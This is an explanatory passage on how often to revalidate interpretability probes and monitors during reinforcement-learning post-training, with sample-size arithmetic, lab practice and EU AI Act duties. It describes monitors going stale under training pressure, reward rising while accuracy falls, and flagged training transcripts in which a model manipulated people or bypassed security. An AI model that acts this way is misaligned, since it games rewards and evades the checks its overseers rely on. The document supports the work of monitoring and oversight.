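No laboratory seems to have published a standard interval, and published practice varies widely. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its probes after every change to the model, because the training loss pushed directly against the probe's score. That is practical for 50 steps, but much less so for a long run on a large model.

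The first check should come before reinforcement learning begins, because a probe built on the base model could already be stale by then. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study of post-training in which most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of the supervised stage.

Checks should then be frequent at the start of the run, when Du and colleagues saw most of the increase in feature strength. One reasonable schedule would be to check at steps 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, doubling each time, which takes only eight checks to reach step 1,280. If a check finds a large change, the overseer can go back to short intervals. Nobody has tested this schedule, and it shouldn't replace a full check of any checkpoint that will serve users. For a model like Cursor's Composer, that would mean a full check about every five hours.

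Checks are needed even when the reward is rising. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Checks that use very few samples can mislead. In another of Verma's examples, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin for a single rate is about 23 percentage points with 36 samples and 6 with 500.

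Anthropic has also monitored activations during reinforcement learning. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile. The flagged transcripts included cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. But if the overseer recalculates a percentile threshold for each checkpoint, the same share of transcripts gets flagged every time, so the number of alarms can't show that the model has become worse.

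### What laboratories have published about their own checks

Laboratories have described how they build and test probes in more detail than how they revalidate them between releases. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on varied inputs but only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their procedure would be easy to repeat on a new release because the training set has only 3,175 examples, though the team would have to regenerate the saved activations.

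Their rule for setting the threshold could also carry over to each release. It minimises a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so each release would get a new threshold based on the same weighting.

A revalidation set also needs very long prompts, where one of their probes missed 88% of attacks, compared with 10% in short ones.

Stricter thresholds require larger reference sets. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers calibrated their safeguards to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that rate, 1,000 benign conversations would produce about one false alarm, too few to show whether the rate had doubled. With 20,000 conversations, a doubling would raise the expected number from 20 to 40.

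Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, on models it had not yet released, while it built a classifier to monitor them. It designed the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. An overseer could likewise pause training to build a new monitor when an existing one fails revalidation and no repair works.

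### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. The Act counts scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a bank's loan model could fall under these provisions while its fraud detector does not.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs.

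A bank that retrains its loan model every month therefore has a reason to document, before launch, how the model may change and the performance limits it must meet. The pipeline's records could help show that each update stayed within those limits. These articles don't set an interval for rechecking an explanation, but Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that its overseers can interpret its output correctly, which would be difficult with an outdated explanation.

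The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for standalone systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company also takes on these provider duties if it substantially modifies or repurposes somebody else's system for a high-risk use. A bank that fine-tunes a general language model to score loan applicants could be in that position, and would then need its own records of what each update changed.
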